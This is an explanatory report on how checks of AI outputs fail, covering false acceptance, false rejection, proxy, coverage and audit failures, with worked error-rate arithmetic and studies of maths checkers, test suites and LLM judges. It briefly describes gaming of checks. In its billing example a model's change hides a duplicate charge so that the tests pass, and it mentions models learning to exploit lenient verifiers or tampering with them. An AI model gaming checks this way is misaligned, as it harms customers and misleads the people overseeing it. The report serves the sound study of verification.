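# How the checking of AI outputs fails: false acceptance, false rejection, proxy failure, coverage failure and audit failure

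## What a verifier does and how the five failures differ

Verifying an AI output means deciding whether it is good enough to use. The output may be an answer to a maths problem, a change to a program, a formal proof, or a booking that an AI agent has cancelled for a customer. Companies verify outputs before they ship them, benchmark authors verify them to compute scores, and developers verify them in bulk to decide which ones a model in training should learn from. The verifier is whatever makes the decision, which may be a short script, a suite of tests, a second model or a person. The term also covers what the decision is based on, such as the answer key, the tests and the pass mark.

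*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026), an audit of four widely used checkers of mathematical answers, describes such a checker as a program that extracts a piece of text, tidies it and compares it with a reference. It notes that each step is a design decision that can go wrong in its own way. The same is true of the larger process around the checker, where someone has to decide what to test for, which cases to try and what to record. Most of the resulting failures fall into five categories: false acceptance, false rejection, proxy failure, coverage failure and audit failure. These categories are a way to organize the failures, not an established taxonomy, and some of the boundaries between them are unclear.

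### The chain of checking

Suppose a company asks a model to repair a billing program that sometimes charges customers twice. Someone first chooses a target, which is the property the check has to establish. Here, the target is that the change stops the double charges and breaks nothing else. Nobody can test that directly, so a criterion stands in for it, such as "these 40 tests pass". The tests cover particular cases, perhaps monthly and yearly subscriptions paid by card. The verifier then gives a verdict on the change, and the system stores a record of the verdict, which someone may later review.

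Suppose the tests check that the customer's invoice shows a single charge, and the model's change hides the second charge from the invoice. All 40 tests correctly pass, but the customer still pays twice. This is a proxy failure, because the output meets the criterion but not the target, even when the verifier applies the criterion without fault. If the change instead breaks refunds and none of the 40 tests issues a refund, this is a coverage failure, because the error lies in a case the verifier never examined.

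The verdict itself can also be wrong. If the test for yearly subscriptions fails but the script that reads the results treats the failure as a pass, the verifier has examined a bad output and accepted it, which is a false acceptance. If a correct change fails because a test compares amounts as text and treats "10.0" and "10.00" as different sums, that is a false rejection. Finally, the record of the check can be inadequate, which is an audit failure. If the log holds only the word "pass" and doesn't show which version of the tests ran, a reviewer six weeks later may be unable to find any of these errors.

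The last two steps are slightly more complicated in real systems. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents write verifiers, counts three possible results of a check: PASS, FAIL and no valid decision, which occurs when the verifier crashes, runs out of time or returns something unreadable. One of the six checks on the benchmark's own material is for provenance, which requires every recorded decision to link to the exact test case and verifier version that produced it.

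### Kinds of verifier

An answer checker compares a model's final answer with a reference answer. It suits mathematics and factual questions with short answers. The hard part is deciding when two pieces of text mean the same thing. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a brittle checker that marks 12/36 wrong because the reference answer is 1/3.

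A test suite checks an AI-written program by running it rather than reading it. Each test gives the program an input and compares the result with the expected one. For agents that act through tools, a similar check inspects the resulting state, for instance whether a cancelled booking is gone from the database.

Proof checkers are the strictest automatic verifiers. The kernel of Lean, a language for formal mathematics, checks a proof step by step and accepts no gaps. But as Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, the kernel certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement. It cannot check whether that statement captures the problem the mathematician had in mind.

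An LLM judge is a large language model used to assess whether an output is correct or good. It may receive a reference answer, a rubric (a list of criteria to score), or just the question and the output. LLM judges can assess essays and medical advice, for which nobody knows how to write an exact test, but irrelevant features of the text, such as a stock opening phrase, can affect their verdicts.

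Human reviewers can notice faults that no one thought to list in advance, but they are slow and expensive, and they get tired. Organisations therefore tend to save them for a recheck, which is a second, more trustworthy look at some of the outputs that already have a verdict.

Much of the measured evidence on verifier error comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a training method named in *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open recipe for training language models. The model in training writes responses to a prompt, and a verifier checks each one against an answer key or a test suite. A response that passes gets a fixed reward, and one that fails gets nothing. The training algorithm then makes rewarded responses more likely. In GRPO, a popular algorithm, the model writes a group of responses to each prompt, and the update depends on how each one scored relative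 to the group. If two of eight responses pass but one of them is wrong, the update reinforces both equally. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) understates how verifiers can fail in RLVR. It presents the absence of a learned reward model, with its errors, as the method's key advantage, and acknowledges only one failure mode, incorrect solutions that pass. The studies that Gupta and Joshi collected also include many verifiers that reject correct answers, and training against any fixed verifier tends to make proxy failure worse.

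### Two error rates and one share

The two basic measures of a verifier's errors are conditional probabilities. The false-acceptance rate is the share of bad outputs that the verifier accepts, and the false-rejection rate is the share of good outputs that it rejects. For example, suppose an AI model writes 1,000 code changes, of which 800 are good and 200 are bad. A verifier with a false-acceptance rate of 10% and a false-rejection rate of 5% would be expected to accept 20 of the bad changes and reject 40 of the good ones.

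| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good changes | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Bad changes | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Total | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

The 20 bad changes that got through are 10% of all bad changes. They are also 20 of the 780 accepted changes, or about 2.6%. This second figure is the accepted-error share, and it answers a different question. Somebody who merges every accepted change wants to know how much of the merged code is bad, and for that person 2.6% is the relevant number. Somebody who wants to compare two verifiers needs the rates. Write $b$ for the share of bad outputs, $a$ for the false-acceptance rate and $r$ for the false-rejection rate:

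$$\text{accepted-error share} = \frac{b\,a}{b\,a + (1-b)(1-r)} = \frac{0.2 \times 0.10}{0.2 \times 0.10 + 0.8 \times 0.95} \approx 0.026$$

The share depends on $b$, so it rises as good outputs become rarer, even if the verifier doesn't change. Of the 220 rejected changes, 40 (18%) are good, far more than one might expect from the 5% rate.

The verifier gives 60 wrong verdicts, but its false acceptances and false rejections partly cancel out in the pass rate. It accepts 78% of the changes, and 80% are good, so anyone who looked only at the pass rate would conclude that the verifier is nearly perfect.

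Either rate alone is also not very informative, because a verifier can get a perfect score on it by giving everything the same verdict. Yin and colleagues found a case close to this extreme on tasks that ask an agent to change the state of an environment. The verifiers that GPT-5.6-sol wrote let through none of the deliberate attacks in the test set, but they also accepted only 23.0% of the valid solutions. A simple way to combine the rates is to subtract both from 1, which gives 0.85 in the worked example. Statisticians call this Youden's index. It equals a good change's chance of passing (95%) minus a bad one's (10%), so a verifier that accepts everything or rejects everything scores 0. The headline score in *VerifierBench* is essentially this index multiplied by 100 and averaged over tasks. GPT-6-astra scored highest, at 62.1, among the 19 models that the benchmark compared in a common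 set-up.

Both rates are averages and can describe a particular case poorly. Cai and colleagues model a verifier as a noisy channel that flips the true verdict with one fixed probability for bad outputs and another for good ones. They acknowledge that this is a simplification, since real errors depend on what the output contains. One of the checkers that Xin audited shows how badly the simplification can fail. When the audit gave it answers that were off by one, it rejected all of them if the correct answer was below 10,000 and accepted all of them if it was 10,000 or more. The cause was a tolerance of one part in ten thousand, which allows an error of 1 once the correct answer reaches 10,000. The false-acceptance rate for such answers averaged 16.0% over the whole test, but it was 0% when the correct answer was below 10,000 and 100% otherwise.

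The table also depends on knowing which 200 changes are bad. In practice nobody knows this, so the rates have to be estimated, usually by rechecking a sample.

### Sorting a case

Given a known error, a few questions in a fixed order will place it:

1. Did the verifier examine the part of the output, or the case, in which the fault lies? If not, this is a coverage failure.
2. If it did, did it apply its criterion correctly? If not, this is a false acceptance (when a bad output passed) or a false rejection (when a good one failed).
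3. If it applied the criterion correctly, did the output meet the criterion without meeting the target? Then this is a proxy failure.

Whatever the answer so far, there is also an audit failure if a later review could not discover the error from the existing records and procedures.

The order of the questions matters because the descriptions overlap. Gupta and Joshi observe that when a maths answer is correct but its reasoning is flawed, whether accepting it counts as an error depends on what the designer wanted. It is an error if the designer wanted valid reasoning, but not if they wanted only a correct final answer. The first question makes this error a coverage failure, because an answer checker reads only the final answer and never examines the faulty steps. It could equally be called a proxy failure, since a correct answer is a poor proxy for good reasoning. Asking first about what was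 examined settles the classification by convention. The convention is practical because a verifier has to examine the steps before anyone can ask how well it judges them.

Sometimes a verifier applies a test faithfully, but the test checks for something the task never required, such as a particular name for a function. The questions above don't classify a good output that fails for this reason. This report counts it as a false rejection because the tests are part of the verifier.

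The five terms describe different aspects of failure. False acceptance and false rejection give the direction of a wrong verdict. Proxy failure and coverage failure explain why a bad output got through even though nobody misapplied the criterion. Audit failure happens later and concerns the checking as a whole, so it can accompany any of the others. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), which sorts reported AI incidents by cause, calls failures of evaluation "meta-failures" because they disable the signal that would have caught other failures. They make up only 10% of the incidents in its dataset, but its authors believe this is a substantial undercount because such failures are rarely reported as incidents. An audit examines the check as the check examines the output, and we should expect audit failures to be reported even less often.

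Some cases are borderline regardless of the order of the questions. Yin and colleagues had to drop 35 of the 37 tasks they had taken from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, because the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. A skipped test checks nothing, so under the first question a fault missed this way is a coverage failure. But the defect is in the program that reads the results, and an engineer would have to fix it there, as with an ordinary false acceptance.

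Crashes are awkward for a similar reason. If a checker crashes on a correct answer and the surrounding system records a fail, the answer has suffered a rejection without an examination. It seems most sensible to count this as a false rejection, because a good output failed, and to log the crash separately because the repair is different. If the crash happens on a wrong answer, the recorded fail looks like good judgement. Xin keeps the two apart for this reason, and the separation matters: one of the four checkers returned a verdict on only 87.3% of a set of correct but reworded answers, and was right about every answer that it managed to judge. (Xin's word for the share of inputs that receive a verdict is "coverage", which is not the sense of "coverage failure".)

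The off-by-one answers can be classified in two ways, depending on the criterion. If the criterion is "equal to the reference", the checker misapplied it and the result is a false acceptance. If it is "within one part in ten thousand of the reference", the checker applied it correctly and the result is a proxy failure. The first reading fits better with treating thresholds as part of the verifier, and Xin scores the case that way. Still, someone who had chosen the tolerance on purpose could reasonably object.

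Published figures mostly don't separate these failures. Papers that report a "false positive" rate usually count every bad output that the verifier accepted, whatever the cause. The false-acceptance rate in the table is calculated the same way, so it covers more than the failure it is named after. Some of the 20 bad changes that passed may have done so because the verifier misjudged them, others because no test covered the fault, and others because the tests measured the wrong thing. Somebody also has to decide which outputs were bad, usually with another verifier, which can also make mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report a study by Zhang of MBPP, a collection of small programming problems, in which the original tests accepted 15.30% of a base model's samples that a larger set of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of these "false positives" were wrong. The larger set had rejected the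 others by mistake, and they had been counted as false acceptances by the original tests.

Other authors classify these failures differently. Gupta and Joshi locate errors at four points in RLVR: the reference answers, the extraction of the answer and the verifier's settings, the checker itself, and any access that lets the model tamper with the verifier. These categories show where to look for a defect, and a single location can produce several of the five failures. For judges that score against a rubric, they also separate verifier error from specification error, a distinction close to the one between a wrong verdict and a proxy failure. They conclude that a better judge fixes only the verifier error. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) also lists five failures, but all five belong to audits of benchmarks, and the list includes only failures that its authors encountered themselves and that are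 not visible in the reported numbers.

### Older names for the two errors

Manufacturers had names for false acceptance and false rejection long before anyone checked a language model's output. Harold Dodge and his colleagues at Bell Laboratories developed the concepts of consumer's risk, the risk that bad goods pass inspection, and producer's risk, the risk that good ones fail, according to the American Society for Quality's biographical page *Harold F. Dodge*. *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (Dodge and Romig, 1929) offered a procedure for protecting the consumer from defective material at the least inspection expense.

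In their classic form, consumer's risk and producer's risk apply to whole lots. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) handbook page *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* describes how an inspector draws a sample of items and rejects the entire lot if the sample contains more than a set number of defectives. Consumer's risk is the probability of accepting a lot whose defect level the consumer would find unacceptable. In measurement science, ISO/IEC (2012) applies the same two terms to single items, with consumer's risk for accepting an item that does not conform and producer's risk for rejecting one that does. This usage is closer to the case of an AI verifier that judges one output at a time.

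*Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide also published by the International Organization of Legal Metrology, contains a short version of the chain of checking: an item, such as a gauge block; a requirement, given as an interval of permissible lengths; a measurement; and a decision. The requirement and the measurement both concern the block's length, which is the property that matters, although the instrument measures it with some uncertainty. But when a test suite stands in for "fixes the bug and breaks nothing", the criterion and the target can be quite different properties, and the terms "false acceptance" and "false rejection" don't obviously cover the resulting errors.

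"False acceptance" and "false rejection" are the usual terms in biometrics, the recognition of people by face, fingerprint or voice. NIST's *false accept rate (FAR)* defines the first rate as the proportion of wrongful identity claims that a system confirms, and NIST's *false reject rate* defines the second as the proportion of truthful claims that it denies. As in the worked example, the denominators are all the bad claims and all the good claims respectively. NIST's *False Match Rate (FMR)* gives the error rate of a single comparison, whereas the false accept rate covers a whole transaction, which may allow several tries. A similar distinction applies when a model may resubmit a code change until it passes, because the rate per submission can then understate the chance that a bad change eventually gets in.

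Biometric systems also show most clearly the tradeoff between false acceptance and false rejection. The software computes a similarity score and accepts anyone whose score meets a threshold. NIST suggests that a good setting for unlocking a phone might let a stranger in once in 10,000 attempts and lock the owner out once in 100,000. A stricter threshold would keep out more strangers but also lock out owners more often. An LLM judge that scores answers out of ten, with a pass mark of seven, uses the same kind of threshold.

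The term "false positive" can mean opposite errors in these fields. In hypothesis testing, it is a Type I error, which in quality control is the producer's risk, defined by NIST as the rejection of a good lot. In most papers on AI verifiers, a "positive" is a pass, so a false positive is a bad output that the verifier accepted, which a quality engineer would call a Type II error.

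## False acceptance: bad outputs that pass

### How a verifier passes a fault it has examined

When a rule-based checker accepts a wrong answer, the cause is often a deliberately lenient rule. One example is the maths checker that accepted off-by-one answers from 10,000 upwards. Xin describes it as a cascade that looks first for an exact text match, then for two numbers that agree within the tolerance, and then for two expressions that an algebra program can show to be equal. The numeric stage presumably exists so that 3.14159 can match π. But the tolerance grows with the correct answer. It is 0.005 for an answer of 50, and 100 for an answer of a million. If the question asks for a count, any error makes the answer wrong.

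Xin made the wrong answers by altering correct ones, so nobody had to judge whether they were wrong. The correct answer was 10,000 or more in 206 of the 1,287 off-by-one cases, and the checker's average false-acceptance rate depends on this mix of small and large numbers. On a benchmark with only small answers, the rate would have been zero. The three other checkers in the audit rejected every off-by-one answer at every size, and comparing whole numbers exactly would fix the defect in this one. The audit didn't measure how often models miss a large answer by one, so the effect on real scores is unknown.

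Rule-based checkers rarely accept wrong answers in mathematics. Gupta and Joshi put their precision at 0.99 or higher, which means that at most about one accepted answer in a hundred is wrong. LLM judges accept wrong answers more often. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one LLM verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers, while a rule checker accepted none, according to figures that the survey takes from Cai and colleagues. The LLM verifier also rejected more of the correct answers (16.2% against 10.4%). Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports an even higher false-acceptance rate on the same problems. A judge picked at random from a pool of eight accepted 50.7% of the wrong answers written by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, along with 93.1% of the right ones. The two studies used different judges and answers, so their rates aren't directly comparable.

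A rule checker compares two strings or two numbers, while an LLM judge makes something closer to a prediction that the answer is right. Any feature of the text that usually accompanies right answers can feed into that prediction, which helps explain why judges accept so many bad outputs. Form can count for more than content, and some judges approve responses that are nearly empty. Gupta and Joshi found that larger judges are not reliably safer. On hard items, general-purpose models lost about 20 points of accuracy as judges, while the best systems lost 8.

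Checkers tend to be lenient, but not all are. AceMath-7B-RM, a model in the survey that scores answers to maths problems, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. The wrong answers in that test were artificially corrupted, so they may have been easier to spot than mistakes a model makes on its own.

Different judges also often accept the same wrong answers, so their false acceptances are not random lapses. Iyengar counted 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems, and a third of them got past at least six of the eight judges. Because some wrong answers persuade most judges, adding more verifiers has limited benefit.

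### The supply of good outputs

The table in the previous section assumed that 80% of the 1,000 code changes were good. Now suppose the same verifier, with a false-acceptance rate of 10% and a false-rejection rate of 5%, checks a batch with a smaller share of good changes.

| Good outputs among 1,000 | Good and accepted | Bad and accepted | Accepted-error share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 760 | 20 | 2.6% |
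| 500 | 475 | 50 | 9.5% |
| 200 | 190 | 80 | 29.6% |
| 100 | 95 | 90 | 48.6% |
| 20 | 19 | 98 | 83.8% |

The share rises because more bad outputs pass and fewer good ones do. This follows from Bayes' theorem, which is easiest to see in odds. A good output is 9.5 times as likely to pass as a bad one (95% against 10%), so a pass multiplies the odds that an output is good by 9.5, whatever those odds were. Odds of 4 to 1 become 38 to 1, and odds of 1 to 4 become about 2.4 to 1.

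For the pool of judges that Iyengar measured, the multiplier is only about 1.8 (93.1% divided by 50.7%). If half the answers are right before such a judge sees them, about 35% of the answers it accepts are still wrong. A verifier that never accepts a bad output is the one exception to all this, since its accepted-error share is zero however poor the supply. (A test in which no wrong answer got through is weaker evidence than that, of course.)

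A team can validate a verifier on easy tasks, find that nearly everything it passes is good, and then move to harder tasks where most of what it passes is wrong. This can happen even if the verifier's error rates stay the same, because the model succeeds less often on harder tasks. The error rates can also change with difficulty. Iyengar found that an LLM verifier of software patches was more lenient on easy issues than on hard ones, which would reduce the effect somewhat in that case.

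### Retrying until something passes

Many systems let a model try again whenever the verifier rejects its output. Let $p$ be the chance that a single attempt is right, $T$ the true-acceptance rate (the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, so 1 minus the false-rejection rate) and $F$ the false-acceptance rate. An attempt is right and passes with probability $pT$. It is wrong and passes with probability $(1-p)F$. Otherwise the verifier rejects it and the system is back where it started. Rejections only cause delay, so the quality of what the system finally hands over depends on the other two probabilities:

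$$\text{share of accepted answers that are right} = \frac{pT}{pT + (1-p)F}$$

With $p$ = 2%, $T$ = 95% and $F$ = 10%, this is 0.019 / (0.019 + 0.098), or about 16%. This matches the last row of the table, but here the case is a model that repeatedly attempts a task it can rarely do.

The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. To see what extra attempts do buy, write $s = pT + (1-p)F$ for the chance that the verifier accepts an attempt. After at most $N$ attempts, the chance that the system has handed over a right answer is

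$$\frac{pT}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^N\right)$$

The second factor, the chance that something has passed by then, approaches 1 as the number of attempts grows. The first factor stays fixed, so the chance of producing a right answer can't exceed it. In the example, ten attempts produce a right answer about 12% of the time and a wrong one about 60% of the time. Fifty attempts produce a right answer 16% of the time and a wrong one nearly all the rest of the time. If the verifier had the same $T$ but never accepted a wrong answer, fifty attempts would succeed 62% of the time and two hundred about 98%.

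The point goes back to Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, who were responding to the hope that a cheap model could match an expensive one by trying often enough. They used HumanEval, a set of small programming tasks, with its original tests as the verifier and a much larger hidden set of tests as the truth. If a strong model is right on its first attempt more often than a weak model is right among its passing solutions, the weak model can never catch up, however much computing power it has. Several models were in this position relative to GPT-4o. (Many of the bad solutions passed because the original tests were thin, which is a coverage failure, but the arithmetic is the same whatever the cause.)

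They also found outputs that pass on later attempts are wrong more often than those that pass on earlier ones, even though each attempt is independent of the last. This happens because easy tasks pass within an attempt or two, so the tasks still being retried are mostly hard ones, where the model is usually wrong.

Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model, using values observed for Llama 3.1 8B. The language model solves 87% of easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and 13% of the hard tasks that make up the rest. The verifier accepts every right solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. These values imply that about one in six solutions that pass on the first attempt are wrong. That share rises to 42% on the second attempt and 58% on the third, although the verifier's error rates stay the same.

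A system should therefore often stop early, even if attempts cost nothing. Stroebl and colleagues scored each accepted correct solution as 1 and giving up as 0, and subtracted a penalty for each accepted wrong solution. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the comparison. With a high enough penalty, the best number of attempts was zero. The best limit was higher for the Code Llama and Command model families, because their share of bad passes rose much more slowly with extra attempts. Stroebl and colleagues do not explain this difference.

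In the most recent treatment, from October 2026, Iyengar proves the formula above for a system that draws $N$ candidates and submits a random one of those that pass. This is equivalent to submitting the first pass, because the candidates arrive in random order. Iyengar also shows that the loss, compared with a verifier that has the same $T$ and no false acceptances, is at most $N$ times $F$. With a false-acceptance rate of 0.1% and ten attempts, that is at most one percentage point, so the ceiling matters only at larger budgets. On some tasks it may hardly matter at all. For most of the competition programming problems that Iyengar tested, the public tests accepted no wrong programs, although for a few they accepted many.

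In the formula, the ceiling depends on the verifier only through the ratio of $T$ to $F$, so a stricter threshold that halves $T$ but cuts $F$ to a tenth raises the ceiling a lot. It also requires more attempts, which is impossible when only one is allowed. Iyengar tested this on AI agents that fix real software issues, using an LLM to score each patch. For agents with one attempt, rejecting patches that scored below 0.5 lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because good patches were lost and nothing replaced them. The best policy used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more.

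Iyengar's planning method, SPLIT, makes such choices automatically. It estimates $p$, $T$ and $F$ from a small set of tasks with known answers, allows for variation between tasks, and picks the number of attempts and the amount of checking that should do best within a budget. On new tasks it came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule in the comparison lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. The formula assumes that attempts at the same task are independent, which is false when a model keeps producing near-copies of one wrong answer. Iyengar acknowledges that the estimates may then be biased, especially when the number of attempts is large.

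### When the generator gets stronger

$F$ depends on the model generating the answers as well as on the verifier. Gupta and Joshi report an example from *Variation in Verification* (2025), a study of how language models verify answers to mathematics, knowledge and natural-language problems. As the generating model got stronger, the true-negative rate of one verifier, which worked without a reference answer, fell from 0.68 to 0.17, so its false-acceptance rate rose from 32% to 83%. A plausible explanation is that stronger models make subtler mistakes.

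Test suites also tend to accept a larger share of the wrong programs written by more accurate models. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval and found that the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a small early model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. The models ranked in nearly the same order by false-acceptance rate as by accuracy (rank correlation 0.97). These are old models, and if the trend continued, the same tests would catch an even smaller share of current models' errors.

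This result is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that weaker models produce more false positives, because the two papers measure different things. Stroebl and colleagues measured the accepted-error share, which is the share of passing programs that are wrong, and it falls as models improve. Iyengar describes the new result as a replication of theirs, but Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass, which rises. Suppose, for illustration, that Vicuna-7B writes a correct program 10% of the time and GPT-4o 85% of the time, and that the tests accept every correct program. With the false-acceptance rates above, about 12% of Vicuna-7B's passing programs are wrong, compared with about 5% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's passes are more trustworthy because it makes far fewer mistakes, even though each mistake is about twenty times as likely to pass.

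A team that upgrades its model may accept fewer errors, but the remaining ones will be those its verifier is least able to catch. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether subtle errors are also the more harmful ones.

Moving the threshold can fix part of the problem for verifiers that produce a score, but not for test suites, which have no threshold. Iyengar tested 19 reward models, which score each answer, on wrong answers from a large and a small Llama model. At a fixed threshold, the larger Llama model's wrong answers passed more often for 16 of the 19 reward models. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its right answers passed, the difference disappeared, with the larger model's wrong answers passing more often for only 9 of the 19. The reward models had been scoring all of the larger model's answers higher, right or wrong.

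There is less evidence on whether the same drift happens within one model as it trains. Gupta and Joshi call this a hypothesis for verifiers that have a reference answer, because the main evidence was gathered outside training, on a verifier without one. Even so, Iyengar's advice to remeasure the error rates whenever the generator changes seems sound, and the extra work is small compared with the risk of trusting a rate measured on another model's mistakes.

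### What a false acceptance costs

False acceptance is usually harder to notice than false rejection. A developer who sees a failed check looks into it and complains if the check was wrong, but a passed check gives nobody a reason to investigate. If the billing program from the previous section passes and still charges people twice, the first person to find out is probably a customer, some weeks later, who doesn't know that a verifier was involved.

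Nobody contests a pass, and some systems recheck only rejections. Cai and colleagues have a small LLM recheck a random sample of the answers their rule checker rejected, but they treat every accepted answer as correct. That is reasonable for a rule checker with almost no false acceptances. With a lenient LLM judge, the same arrangement would recheck the rejections and leave the more suspect acceptances unchecked. Benchmarks can also miss false acceptances. Stroebl and colleagues point out that the gaps they found would have been invisible if they had used HumanEval's original tests both to select solutions and to score them.

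Accepted errors also get reused when an agent works in steps, because it treats each accepted result as a premise for the next. If 2.6% of accepted results are wrong at each step, and the errors are independent, a chain of ten steps is free of errors only about 77% of the time. The verifier may be right to approve step ten given the earlier results, even if one of those results is wrong.

The other common use of accepted outputs is as training data. Developers often have a model write many solutions, keep those that pass and train on them, so any wrong solution that passes becomes a training example. Stroebl and colleagues suspected that this would limit how much weak models can gain from such data, but they didn't test it. Some studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey come closer to a test. Zhu and Kang trained models against answer keys that contained the model's own wrong answers, which is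 roughly what happens when accepted errors are used as references. Accuracy averaged over five maths benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong, and by 9.8 points when all of it was. Cai and colleagues trained four models on the verdicts of an LLM judge, and all four did worse on average than when they trained on a rule checker's verdicts. One of them, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, scored lower after training on the judge's verdicts than before (8.7% against 12.6%). Judges also reject correct answers, so false acceptance can't be assumed to explain all of these losses.

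False acceptance does not always do much damage. In Zhang's study of MBPP, tests that let wrong programs through inflated the reward during training but did not affect accuracy on held-out problems. The damage is much greater when a model learns to produce whatever the verifier wrongly accepts, a problem covered in the section on proxy failure.

There is some evidence that false acceptance is worse than false rejection in training. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Rad and colleagues, who trained a model to write code while flipping verdicts at random. They held Youden's index at 0.3 and varied the mix of errors. The model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 when there were no errors. The difference between the two error types is modest, but ranking verifiers by Youden's index would have missed it because the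 index treats both errors as equally bad.

How much false acceptance matters in use depends on the harm each kind of error does. Suppose an accepted good output has a value of 1 and an accepted bad one does harm $C$. Relying on the verifier's passes then does more good than harm, on average, only if $C$ is smaller than the ratio of good to bad outputs among those it accepts. For the verifier in the table, $C$ must be below 38 when 80% of outputs are good, below about 2.4 when 20% are, and below 0.2 when 2% are. In security-critical code, $C$ can easily exceed 38, because one accepted flaw may give an attacker a way in. More generally, false acceptance tends to be the more harmful error when the action can't be undone, when the fault stays hidden for a long time or when many later results build on the output. The same is true when the model can simply try again, since a false rejection then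 wastes only an attempt. Stroebl and colleagues don't estimate $C$ for any real application, and it would be hard to do so in advance.

False acceptance does less harm than false rejection when a later step easily catches the error. If an expert reads every accepted draft before anyone uses it, a bad one wastes a few minutes. When a verifier shortlists candidate molecules for a decisive laboratory test, a false acceptance leads to one extra test, whereas a false rejection may throw away the only molecule that works.

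## False rejection: good outputs that fail

### Full stops, unstated demands and wrong keys

Some checkers compare text so strictly that they reject correct answers over punctuation or number format. Math-Verify, a library from Hugging Face for checking mathematical answers, accepts one half written as a fraction in LaTeX, the typesetting code that models use for formulas. Xin found that two configurations of the library reject the same fraction when a full stop or a line break follows it. In an example from Cai and colleagues, a problem asks for the probability that exactly four of seven islands have treasure. The answer key gives 448/15625, and the model answered 0.028672. The two numbers are exactly equal, but an exact-match checker failed the answer.

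Good outputs also fail when the verifier enforces a requirement that isn't in the task. In one VerifierBench task, an agent must submit a credit-card application and record a closure reason, and may look up the customer's past disputes. GPT-6-astra wrote a verifier for this task with a list of permitted tools that omitted the lookup. The verifier failed all nine valid solutions in the test set for using the lookup, without checking whether the application had gone through.

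The third cause is a wrong answer key, which makes even a flawless comparison fail the right answer. Yin and colleagues dropped five tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models call software functions with the right arguments. The keys for these tasks conflicted with the tasks' rules on when a model may leave out an argument that has a default value, so a model could follow the rules and still fail. According to Gupta and Joshi, 16.4% of the model answers that Zhu and Kang collected as wrong for their training experiment were in fact correct, and had been rejected because the key was incomplete or the comparison had failed. A wrong key can also cause false acceptance on the same question, because any wrong answer that matches it passes.

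### Rewriting correct answers

Xin measured false rejection, as with false acceptance, by altering correct answers, but this time only in ways that kept their meaning, such as adding a full stop or leaving a fraction unreduced. The checker compared each altered answer with the original, so every rejection was an error.

The audit used 4,990 reference answers, of which 2,990 came from existing collections of maths problems. The other 2,000 were synthetic, because forms such as sets and intervals are rare in those collections. Testing 43 kinds of rewrite with four checker configurations produced 307,420 verdicts. Some of these don't measure false rejection, because the rewrite deliberately changed the meaning or was one that a checker might reasonably reject, such as putting "The answer is" in front. The acceptance rates are based on 22,953 to 31,266 verdicts per configuration.

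| Configuration | Verdicts counted | Accepted | Rejected | No verdict | Accepted, all 31,266 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 28,570 | 95.2% | 4.8% | 0% | about 87% |
| Three-stage cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 0% | 12.7% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX setting | 31,266 | 79.9% | 20.1% | 0% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 22,953 | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% | about 42% |

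Xin describes the spread from 53.8% to 95.2% as a comparison on identical inputs, but the counts in the second column differ. The audit scored each configuration only on the kinds of rewrite it is supposed to handle, which is fair to the software but makes the comparison uneven. The last column adds the excluded rewrites back in, using the audit's separate rejection rates for them. On this common set, the string normaliser loses its lead over the cascade, and the plain-expression setting looks even worse. Which column matters depends on whether the outputs to be checked will contain the excluded forms.

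Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures under the LaTeX setting and 74.1% under the plain-expression setting. Hugging Face had earlier blamed such failures on the difficulty of parsing LaTeX, but stripping a trailing full stop is much easier than writing a better parser. The 93.0% is high partly because about half of the rewrites changed only whitespace or punctuation. The LaTeX setting rejected these about as often (37.2%) as it rejected rewrites involving sets (37.5%). Real outputs will have a different mix of variations, and the audit did not estimate the effect on any model's score. Still, the two Math-Verify settings disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites, so scores from papers that don't report their settings may not be comparable.

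Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers reject, on average, 7% to 14% of models' correct answers in mathematics and 42% to 65% in general science, where correct answers vary more in wording.

Two other widely quoted figures are easy to misread. An audit of 226,000 rejected answers found that 38.5% were correct. This is the share of rejections that were wrong, not the share of correct answers that were rejected, although Cai and colleagues and Xin both quote it as a false-negative rate. Gupta and Joshi give a false-negative figure of 10.4% for a rule checker on MATH-500. Cai and colleagues, who measured it, divided the 52 wrongly rejected answers by all 500 answers, correct and incorrect. The false-rejection rate, which counts only the correct answers, must therefore be higher. The same applies to the LLM verifier's error rates in that comparison (16.2% and 33.6%), which also use all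 500 answers as the denominator.

### Crashes and other missing verdicts

The cascade gave no verdict on any of the 634 set rewrites or 2,062 unreduced fractions, while the string normaliser rejected them all. If a log recorded both outcomes as "fail", the two checkers would look equally bad at judging these answers. But the cascade needs a parser that can read them, while the string normaliser needs a better rule for deciding when two answers are equal.

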